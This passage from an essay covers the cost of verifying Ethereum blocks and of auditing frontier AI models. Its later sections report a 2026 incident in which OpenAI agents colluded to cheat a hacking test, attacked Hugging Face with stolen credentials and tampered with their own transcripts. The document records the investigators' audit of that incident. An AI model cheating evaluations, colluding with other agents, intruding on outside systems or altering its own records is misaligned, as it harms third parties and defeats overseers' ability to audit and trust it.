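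The Ethereum Foundation (2025) wants people to be able to generate proofs at home. Its July 2025 definition of real-time proving requires a proof within ten seconds for 99% of blocks, on hardware that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts, roughly what many houses can supply. Running that hardware at 10 kilowatts all year would cost about $17,500 in electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about $32 for an ordinary node.

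Early systems far exceeded the power limit. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum hitting real-time zk-proof milestone is ‘ZK man on the moon moment’* reported in 2025 that one system needed nearly 100 kilowatts, and Buterin objected that its proving times were averages. The slowest blocks matter most for security, because an attacker can design a block to be hard to prove. Kadianakis reported that by December 2025 provers could handle 99% of blocks in under ten seconds on the target hardware. Axiom said in 2026 that a preview of its software could keep pace with Ethereum on four high-end graphics cards, at 100 bits of security.

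Ethereum does not yet rely on proofs to check its blocks. In October 2026, an Ethereum Foundation engineer was producing block proofs in six to seven seconds on Sepolia, a test network, using two sets of eight graphics cards. The engineer told validators to keep executing blocks themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026).

Even at that speed, the proofs would arrive too late on the main network, where the schedule for each block leaves only one or two seconds for proving. According to *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026*, Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, should extend that to between six and nine seconds. A prover that takes six or seven seconds would then just about finish in time, with very little margin for a difficult block. As of late November, the upgrade was running only on test networks.

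Developers plan to introduce the proofs gradually. Wedderburn, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *EIP-8025*, drafted a standard that would let validators choose to check proofs instead of executing blocks. Risitano and Hagopian (2026), in *EIP-8025*, explained that keeping proofs optional limits the damage if the new cryptography has a flaw, and lets developers gain experience before they consider making proofs mandatory. Under the plan described in The Block's *Ethereum devs plan Layer 1 zkEVM rollout*, validators would also check three independent proofs of each block, so a bug in one proof system would not be enough to get a false block accepted.

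### When only a few people can build or prove blocks

Validity proofs make checking cheap for everybody except the prover. At the Foundation's limit of $100,000, a proving machine costs about 137 times as much as the $730 Ethereum node that ARK Invest and Glassnode priced. In the Chinese newsletter article *你的钱包真的在验证以太坊吗* ("Is Your Wallet Really Verifying Ethereum?"), ethpanda warns that a few large data centers could end up doing all the proving. They could then refuse to prove certain blocks, or attackers could target them.

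Specialists already build most of Ethereum's blocks. CVJ.CH's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade* reported in June 2026 that over 88% of blocks came through MEV-Boost, software that connects validators with professional builders. The builders order transactions to earn extra income, and their blocks pass through a small number of outside relays. The Glamsterdam upgrade would replace the relays with rules in Ethereum itself, but most validators would probably still get their blocks from specialists.

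Buterin accepts some concentration among the companies that build and prove blocks, as long as one honest participant is enough to get a transaction included. If a hundred companies can prove blocks and 99 refuse to handle Alice's payment, the remaining one can still include it. This works only if newcomers can afford to enter the market, so he wants to keep the cost of building and proving low. Checks that take little computation prevent a small group of builders from making up balances, but they can't force the builders to include anyone's transactions.

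Developers have proposed a rule that would make it harder for builders to leave out valid transactions. The rule is the main feature planned for the upgrade after Glamsterdam. The Block reports that at a meeting in late November 2026, some developers argued for dropping it to concentrate on protection against quantum computers. The meeting ended without a decision.

### Sharding and its limits

The methods so far reduce the work of checking a block. Sharding instead divides this work among nodes by splitting the blockchain into parts and assigning each node only some of them. Nodes check the other parts using fraud proofs or validity proofs, together with sampling.

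In the design Buterin described in 2021, a central chain coordinates the parts, and each node must keep up with both that chain and one part. A more powerful node can handle a larger part and coordinate more parts, so doubling each node's capacity roughly quadruples the network's.

An ordinary blockchain can run with one full node, but a sharded one needs many because each node checks only part of the transactions. If each node processes 50 transactions per second and the network handles 10,000, it needs at least 200 nodes to cover them all. Buterin raises this minimum to about 1,000, because several nodes should check each part and some will go offline. Ten times the capacity would need ten times as many nodes. He considers a minimum of 1,000 almost certainly safe, 10,000 arguably risky and a million unacceptable.

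The network can't simply adjust its capacity to the number of users, because it has no reliable way to count them. One person can run many nodes, and a large group may leave at once. A high minimum number of nodes also weakens the defense against a hostile takeover, since the people who reject the attackers' rules need enough nodes to run their own chain.

Neumueller counts well over 1,000 Ethereum nodes, and *Block & Blob Propagation with PeerDAS* uses a higher figure, 20,000. But so far Ethereum has divided only the storage of blobs among its nodes. Every full node that doesn't rely on proofs still executes every transaction on the main chain.

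Storing old data is a separate problem. Buterin's sharded design would have produced about 1.3 MB per second, or 40 TB a year. With ten times the capacity and the extra information people need to search the records, he estimated a total of 40 petabytes after a decade, close to the 50 petabytes the Internet Archive used at the time. Sampling guarantees only that the data was available when the block appeared. If everyone later deletes it, nobody can rebuild it from the fingerprints in the headers, which are only useful for detecting fake copies.

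### The verifier's dilemma

The miners who extended the invalid chain in July 2015 had signaled that they would enforce the new rule, but they did not, and several large ones lost more than $50,000 in income as a result. They had been skipping checks to start on the next block sooner, which gave them a better chance of winning the reward for it.

Luu and co-authors named this the verifier's dilemma in 2015. Checking uses resources and earns nothing, and if everyone else checks, there is rarely anything to find. The temptation to skip checking grows as blocks get bigger. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues measured how much a miner could gain by skipping it (*Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, 2020). They timed about 324,000 Ethereum transactions on a real machine and fed the results into a simulation of ten equal miners, one of whom never checked.

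At Ethereum's limit at the time, 8 million gas, a miner with 10% of the network's power raised its income by less than 2% by skipping the checks on other miners' blocks. At 128 million gas, checking a block took a little over three of the roughly 12 seconds between blocks, and skipping raised the miner's share of rewards from 10% to 12.2%, a gain of about 22%. Small miners gain the most from skipping because they have to check more of other people's blocks. A miner with 40% of the network's power would gain only about 14%.

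Alharby and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first lets miners check several transactions at once. The second deliberately adds invalid blocks, so that a miner who skips checks sometimes builds on one and loses the reward.

| Change in the skipping miner's income | 8 million gas | 128 million gas |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Gain under 2% | Gain about 22% |
| Parallel checking on four processors | Gain about 1% | Gain about 12% |
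| 4% of blocks deliberately invalid | Loss about 5% | Gain about 14% |

These are worst-case figures, because the simulation assumed full blocks and left out simple payments, which are quick to check. They also describe Ethereum before 2022, when validators began taking turns instead of racing, so a head start is now worth less. Alharby and colleagues thought the pressure might persist, since a validator who spends too long checking could miss its turn. Glamsterdam includes a version of their first remedy. Each block will list the accounts it touches, which lets nodes process unrelated transactions in parallel.

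Paying people to find errors does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose it costs $1 to check a block and the network pays $1,000 to whoever reports an invalid one. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one block in a thousand is invalid. But if everyone checks, cheating becomes pointless, so invalid blocks disappear and checkers earn nothing. Some of them then stop checking, and cheating becomes attractive again. Planting invalid blocks breaks this cycle because it gives careful checkers something to find even when everyone is honest. It also wastes everyone's time on blocks that were never meant to count, and Alharby and colleagues expected Ethereum to be very hesitant to do it.

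Checking a validity proof takes so little work that the temptation to skip it largely disappears. Proving then becomes the unpaid job. The Ethereum Foundation describes the provers in the new standard as working "altruistically", and the draft uses the same word. Proving costs about $99,000 a year, which a few companies or foundations could easily pay, but the network would then depend on their willingness to continue.

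### Partially stateless nodes

If proofs become reliable and take little computation, people will no longer need a full node to check whether a block is valid. Buterin's other reason for running one would remain, because people without a node would still have to ask a company's server for their balances.

Cryptography can hide the content of a request from the company's server, but Buterin thinks the most trustworthy version is too expensive to be practical and will probably stay expensive. The server also still receives the internet address and time of each request, and the pattern can reveal a lot about the sender.

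In *A local-node-favoring delta to the scaling roadmap*, Buterin calls his lighter node "partially stateless". An ordinary node needs the whole state because any transaction might touch any account. A stateless node can receive the relevant balances with each block, plus Merkle paths that prove they match the previous state's fingerprint, or it can check a validity proof. Buterin's node checks blocks in the same way, then updates the accounts it stores.

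A node's owner might store everything except known spam, or only the accounts used in the past two years and a few popular tokens. The owner can look up stored data privately. Other lookups fail unless the owner has allowed the node to query an outside server. Buterin intended this design to keep personal nodes practical even if Ethereum's gas limit grew 10 to 100 times. A researcher replying to the proposal suggested storing only the basic data for every account, which would cut storage about 25-fold and still let a node screen incoming transactions.

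Buterin also wants nodes to delete old blocks after about 36 days. Each node would keep a small share of the older history, encoded so that the network could rebuild the full history if some nodes disappeared. In February 2026, the Ethereum Foundation (2026) listed deleting old history as a short-term goal and statelessness as a long-term one.

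## The computing cost of testing a frontier model

Testers have to give an AI system tasks and see what it does, because nobody has written exact rules for a safe AI system like the ones a blockchain's full nodes use to reject false blocks. Testers pay for computing on every run, and the runs have become much longer since 2022.

### From short answers to training runs

HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, tests language models in 42 scenarios. In most of them, the model reads a question or passage and answers once. Testing one commercial model on HELM cost between $85 and $10,926, depending mainly on its developer's prices, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face article by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI testing.

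An agent needs more computing per task because at each step the model processes the whole record of the task so far, including any web pages it has opened. Developers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but a long task can still use millions of tokens.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine tests, an average of $1.84 a run. The cost of running a single agent through GAIA, a test of general-assistant skills, ranged from $7.80 to $2,829. Some of the difference comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. On a web-browsing test, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%.

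Some newer tests make the agent train AI models, so the tester pays for graphics cards as well as tokens. MLE-Bench allows an agent 24 hours on a graphics card for each of 75 data-science competitions. That is 1,800 hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. The tokens for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, roughly doubled the bill. In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce 20 research papers from scratch. With OpenAI's o1, the tokens cost about $400 per paper, and grading by a second model added $66.

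| Test | What the system has to do | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Answer questions in 42 scenarios | $85–$10,926 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Carry out general-assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Train models for 75 competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The most expensive HELM evaluation cost more than PaperBench does, but it produced thousands of answers, while PaperBench produces 20 results at about $475 each. A score based on so few results is much less certain, and the obvious fix is to repeat the test.

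A single run can overstate how reliable an agent is. In one customer-service test, agents that completed 60% of tasks on a single run completed only 25% on all eight of eight runs. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would raise its bill from $40,000 to about $320,000, and eight PaperBench evaluations of one agent would cost more than $75,000. The leaderboard has stopped adding new models while its organizers work on reliability.

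### What testing costs in late 2026

Newer models can cost more per run than the leaderboard's average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs an index of nine tests covering coding, science and office work. In October, the ten highest-scoring models it compared cost between $0.96 and $13.04 per task. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place, costing $26.54 and taking 44 minutes per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At that price, the 4,000 runs in the invented audit from the first section would cost about $106,000 instead of $80,000.

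We estimate that one pass through the index's nine tests costs at least about $17,000. Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens, which cost $11,000 at the listed $40 per million. It also read 28.3 billion tokens, which added at least $5,660, assuming all of them qualified for the lowest rate, the $0.20 per million that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists for repeated text.

A single test of a frontier model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games that come without instructions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports costs of $17,332 to $49,791 for one evaluation. The cheapest evaluation had one of the best scores, 98.6%. It used OpenAI's own features for carrying the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The most expensive evaluation scored 35.2% with the model's lowest reasoning effort and ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which the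 model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. A model that hasn't worked out a game probably uses many tokens on pointless moves. An outside tester who doesn't know how to set a model up well can therefore pay more and get a misleadingly low score.

Tests also become obsolete quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a top ARC-AGI-3 score of 30% at the end of July 2026. By September 2, the top score was 99.95%. The test can no longer distinguish between the best models, so someone has to pay for a harder one. ARC Prize had tested its games on about 500 people at $115 per session, which comes to at least $57,500 before any bonuses.

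Open-ended tasks can use up almost any budget. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, describes a test that gives models $300 of computing for each of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the evaluation cost about $20,000. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the number of solved problems to five and the total cost to more than $220,000.

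Epoch AI also worked with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, to develop MirrorCode, a test in which an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing the original code. The Decoder reports that one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas earlier coding tests often capped spending at $1 to $10 per task. The public ranking now uses 30 tasks with three runs each, and Epoch AI allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per run. If every run used its full token allowance, the total cost would be $180,000 even at Fable 5.2's lowest rate.

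### How the budget changes the result

A tester could save money by returning to the old caps, but the models would then appear less capable than they are. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this for hacking tasks using the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that for the best current models this horizon was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

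Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap on tokens cuts them off first. Across hacking and software tasks, AISI found that a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. One hacking exercise would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A token cap that was reasonable for last year's models therefore hides more of what this year's models can do. Over the past year, the hacking horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

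Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per run would increase the cost of testing one model from $1,775 to $35,500 if every run reached the cap. This estimate uses the design of AISI's earlier study, which ran each of 71 hacking exercises ten times per model. It also assumes an average price of $1 per million tokens, which is plausible when most of the input is repeated text. The real difference would be smaller because agents finish many tasks early.

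This is a serious problem for auditing because an auditor who can't afford long runs will tend to underestimate how capable, and so how dangerous, a system is. Repeating the short runs would only make the auditor more confident in a figure that is too low.

AISI recommends reporting how the score changes with the computing budget and checking whether the score has leveled off. AISI is also trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, but it is not yet known whether this can work. Not every test needs a huge budget. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. Extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

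### Shrinking the tests

Researchers have found ways to test models with far fewer questions. The Hugging Face article reports that Perlitz and colleagues found HELM could rank models in almost the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. Their method uses a little computing to test every model, then more to test only the leading ones. Another group cut a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. This works because most questions add little information. For example, a question that every good model answers correctly doesn't help tell those models apart.

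The best general method reduces the cost of testing agents by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. It keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts completed. Each remaining task still requires a long run, and its result can vary between attempts. Agent benchmarks also have far fewer tasks to begin with. PaperBench has 20 papers, so a hundredth of it would be less than one paper. The method would reduce the $320,000 cost of the leaderboard's eight repeats to between $91,000 and $160,000.

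Tests that include training can hardly be made smaller, because nobody has found a general way to learn how a trained model performs without training it. Testing a new model design on The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets, involves training it on each dataset with five different settings, for a total of 80 runs of 12 hours each. Developers can cut the cost of such tests only by measuring less. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench that costs about $4,200 because it never runs the agent's code, but that version can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

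Auditors may save even less than these figures suggest, because the researchers were trying to preserve rankings. An auditor needs to know what a particular system can do, which its rank doesn't show. The filter for agents is especially a problem for auditors because it removes the tasks that earlier agents almost never completed, which is where a dangerous new ability would first appear.

### Ruling out rare failures

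An auditor may also want to show that a system almost never does something harmful, such as deleting a user's files without permission. Suppose it does this with probability *p* on each run. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the auditor needs enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

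The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 runs with no failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | At $1.84 a run | At $26.54 a run | At $100 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $552 | $7,962 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,520 | $79,620 | $300,000 |
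| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,200 | $796,200 | $3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $5.5 million | $80 million | $300 million |

The first two prices are the leaderboard's average and the cost of an index task with Fable 5.2. A price of $100 is realistic for longer work. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, estimates that on the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, it costs roughly 3% of what a human would. By that estimate, a $100 run replaces about 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour.

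At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a product that handles a million tasks a day would still fail 100 times a day. If the auditor sees one failure during testing, the number of runs needed to support the same claim rises from 30,000 to about 47,000.

Data availability sampling needs only about 30 requests because its encoding forces anyone hiding even a small part of the data to withhold a large share of it. But nobody knows how to encode an AI system so that a rare failure shows up in half of its runs.

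The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the situations the system will encounter in use. Repeated runs of the same few tasks don't meet that assumption. If every task in the customer-service test had been equally difficult, agents with a 60% success rate would have passed all eight runs on about 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸). The actual figure was 25%, because some tasks are reliably easy and others are reliably hard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

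Suppose an auditor reaches 30,000 runs by repeating 100 tasks 300 times each. If whether the model fails depends entirely on the task, the repeats add no information, and the auditor has in effect made 100 observations. That is enough to rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Writing 30,000 different realistic tasks would solve this, but it would probably cost more than running them.

Real use also differs from testing. Some users will deliberately search for a way to make the system fail, and the system may behave differently if it recognizes a test. If the auditor's checks catch only half of the failures, the auditor needs twice as many runs. The auditor must also restart the count of clean runs with each new version of the system.

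Most of these problems make the table's figures too low. An auditor can find a failure much more cheaply by concentrating on situations that are likely to provoke it, but this doesn't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. METR does not report the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, partly because this would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. It normally makes about 1,000 runs per model. Even if the runs were all independent and none failed, they could rule out only failure rates above 0.3%.

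### Falling prices and rising bills

One might reasonably expect these costs to disappear as AI gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly AI prices are falling. It combines records of token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three tests. It then calculates how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time, using models that offered the best performance at their price.

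The cost fell about fivefold a year for science questions and nearly twelvefold for competition mathematics. The estimate for a software test was also close to fivefold, but it rested on only 13 data points and was consistent with no fall. Better algorithms account for an estimated threefold fall a year, with cheaper hardware and competition also contributing.

Yet the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can happen at once. If the price of a given amount of work falls tenfold but setting a new record takes 100 times as much work, the record costs ten times as much. Across all the models studied, the cost of running a test stayed about the same or rose.

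Several 2026 releases from Anthropic followed this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reports that the cost per task nearly doubled because the model used more tokens and took many more steps on office work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5, and the added cost outweighed a large discount on repeated text.

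| New model and predecessor | Change in token prices | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, after Sonnet 4.6 | None | $1.20 to $2.29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, after Fable 5 | Repeated text 75% cheaper | $3.14 to $3.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, after Fable 5.1 | Down 20% | $13.04 to $26.54 |

The index became much harder between the second and third rows, so the rows can't be compared. It also changed slightly within the third row. Even so, a bill twice as high at prices 20% lower implies that Fable 5.2 used roughly two and a half times as many tokens per task.

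Testing costs need not keep rising. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index at about an eighth of the cost. But an auditor has to test the model the developer has released, whatever it costs to run, and cannot switch to a cheaper one as a customer can.

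Waiting for prices to fall doesn't help an auditor much either. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing the token price of an existing proprietary model. Prices fall mostly because newer models reach the same score for less money. A university that wants to test last year's model, if the developer still offers it, will therefore usually pay last year's price.

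Meanwhile, the capabilities that worry auditors get cheaper for everyone else to use. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that testing new capabilities thoroughly and on time would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Cottier argued that this was worth paying early, because many more people can afford to use a capability soon after it first appears.

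## The expert labour an audit takes

Cheaper tokens would reduce only an audit's computing costs. People would still have to decide what to test, build the tasks, measure how well humans do on them, interview the developer's staff, read transcripts, and judge whether the evidence supports a claim.

### Work that cheaper computing does not replace

Extra computing power won't reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. For example, an auditor who tests only whether a system can break into networks won't find out whether it deceives its users.

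Building tasks that work is difficult even for specialists. ExploitGym, a hacking test, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks the agent to break in using that flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the test makers' estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break into that way. A model that solved every solvable task would score only 60–70%, and an auditor who didn't know about the faulty tasks would underestimate the model's ability.

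People also have to write new tasks when the old ones may be in models' training data. METR measures AI agents with a set of software tasks called HCAST. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that almost two-thirds of these tasks carry some risk that models have already been exposed to relevant material, and that around a third have solutions in models' training data.

Comparing AI with human experts becomes more expensive as AI improves. Before testers can say that a model completes a 20-hour task, they must establish that it takes an expert 20 hours. If three experts attempt it at $150 an hour, the task costs $9,000 before any AI system has tried it, and a 40-hour task costs twice as much. Cutting these costs is risky. Transformer describes METR's method of collecting human completion times as a much bigger problem than the leaked solutions.

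People also need to read the transcripts. METR has both people and language models read those from its own evaluations to check for cheating, Cotra says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. Sloan's *Digital pantograph* gives a reason to keep the human readers. A person who reads documents to answer a set of questions also comes away with new questions, while a language model returns only the answers.

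Judging evidence takes specialists even when the developer has done all the testing. In 2025 OpenAI ran experiments to test whether someone could make its model gpt-oss-120b dangerous by retraining it. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. The review was deliberately limited to one question about one model, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

### Six days at OpenAI

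An investigation in the summer of 2026 involved most of these tasks. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym began exchanging unauthorized messages and working together on ways to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to look for clues about how OpenAI scored the test.

Three researchers investigated: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The Indian Express reports that they could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where they worked until 10 each night for six days.

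The METR team had about 1,300 transcripts to cover, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits, and the team estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the team back twice, each time with more data or more computing.

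| Visit | Transcripts available | Token limit per minute | What the team learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later 285 | 40 million | The incident was far larger than expected |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 180 million | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 400 million | Agents had run large joint projects and tampered with their own transcripts |

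The most valuable work may have been a simple check during the second visit. The team picked 100 messages at random and searched its transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six of the 15. If the transcripts had covered 90% of the activity, the chance of tracing six or fewer would have been less than one in 100,000.

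OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied a much fuller set for the third visit, and the team could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in that set, though a few of the links were tentative.

The check changed the findings and took very little computing, but someone had to suspect that the data was incomplete. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says the team discovered the tampering on its second-to-last day. If the investigation had ended on schedule in July, the public might never have heard about the tampering from an independent source.

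### Ten minutes per transcript

The team's figures give two simple ratios:

3 researchers × 6 days = 18 researcher-days

1,300 transcripts ÷ 18 researcher-days ≈ 72 transcripts per researcher-day

$400,000 ÷ 1,300 transcripts ≈ $308 of credits per transcript

Reviewing 72 transcripts in a 12-hour day leaves ten minutes for each. A million-token transcript is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In ten minutes, the researchers could have read about 0.3% of it, even if they did nothing else. Reading 1,300 such transcripts in full would take 65,000 hours, or about 32 years of full-time work, and would cost almost $10 million at $150 an hour.

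The first ratio shows that three people could not have read all the material themselves. It doesn't show how much they did read or whether their conclusions were right. It also understates the pace, because most of the transcripts arrived for the last visit, when each researcher had about 200 to cover per day. But the 18 days exclude about three weeks of drafting and revising off site, and the time OpenAI's staff spent answering questions and collecting data.

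The $308 in credits per transcript paid for more than a single reading, including sorting the messages, searching the same transcripts repeatedly, and analysis that the team redid when better data arrived. A simpler incident could cost much less per transcript.

At $150 an hour, 18 twelve-hour days of expert work come to $32,400, less than a tenth of the value of the credits. But labor still limited how much the team could verify. More credits would not have helped much with checking, because the AI agents that analyzed the data had already produced well over a thousand pages for three people to review.

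Without OpenAI's gift, many independent bodies could not have afforded the computing. It would have used 40% of the $1 million yearly budget of the smallest of the ten bodies imagined in the first section.

OpenAI's rate limits also capped how fast the team could work. If tokens cost an average of $1 per million, the credits would have bought 400 billion. Processing them nonstop would take about a week at the first visit's rate limit and about 17 hours at the last visit's.

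### How the AI readers performed

The analysis agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They searched the transcripts for 12 kinds of behavior, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For each passage they flagged, they explained the context and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the top-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote reports for the researchers.

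The researchers read many of the messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts, usually ones an analysis agent had picked out. Wijk and colleagues give no rate for their checks. They say they checked as much as possible but still had to defer substantially to the agents. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team did its best to check the most important claims by hand. For three of the 12 searches, the team did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

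The agents made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed tampering that the team eventually found in at least 96 transcripts.

Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters that the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express. The analysis agents tended to accept the reasons that the agents under investigation gave for their actions. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote up the incident failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the attacker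 had approval from the other agents.

Mistakes of this kind take a long time to catch. A researcher had to go back to the original passage and understand it in context, because neither analysis agent had plainly lied and looking for a false statement in the summary would not reveal the error. The attackers' private vocabulary made the passage harder to understand. For example, they used "poisoned" for an agent that had seen an answer it was not supposed to have.

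Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader added another risk, because it had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The team saw no sign that it was deliberately hiding anything, but Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that they would have found it very hard to tell if it had been.

Still, the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but the work would have taken that researcher 32 years.

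A later experiment, described in *How good are slop-vestigators?*, gives a rough idea of what people add. AI models received the logs of a similar incident and had up to two hours to write a report. The best covered about half of 38 findings from a report by human investigators. A 3,000-word limit on the models' reports may have lowered their scores. But the models had an easier job in one respect, because they received a fixed set of logs and didn't have to work out whether anything was missing.

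Greenblatt expects the work to get harder because he thinks agents' ability to carry out large projects is improving faster than AI's ability to help people understand those projects. The agents in this case also reasoned in ordinary language, which future systems may not do. This is one investigator's judgment after one incident, but if he is right, audits will need more expert time even as experts get better tools.

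### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI allowed the team to describe the general terms of the investigation, which were restrictive.

| Area | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI added |
| Dates | June 26 to July 13, 2026 |
| Models | No use of the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Data | Available on request, with no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
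| Publication | OpenAI could remove other non-public information and allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |

The seven questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its fixes were adequate. Weeks earlier, METR had called for investigations into how training and deployment produce the motives behind such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

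The dates excluded the days after July 13, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where one of the investigators works, told reporters that this period was probably the more important part for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

Without the main model, the team could not rerun the test under different conditions to see what had caused the behavior. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers could not use it either.

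Some readers concluded that a report on these terms could not count as independent. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the idea that AI companies need such restrictions to protect their secrets. Khlaaf argued that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though companies in those industries also care about their intellectual property. In November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made a similar complaint about OpenAI's next round of outside assessments, arguing that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the investigators examine.

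An OpenAI spokesperson responded to criticism of the August investigation by saying that the company had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. The spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and said OpenAI would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. OpenAI also published its own, less detailed report on the full two months. METR's team did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it, although OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding.

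Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They admit this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and they credit OpenAI with being forthcoming and sharing more data when asked.

There is little evidence that OpenAI removed the main findings. The published report is very unflattering to the company, and the team states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any removals disclosed in the report. It is harder to tell how much the team softened its own wording.

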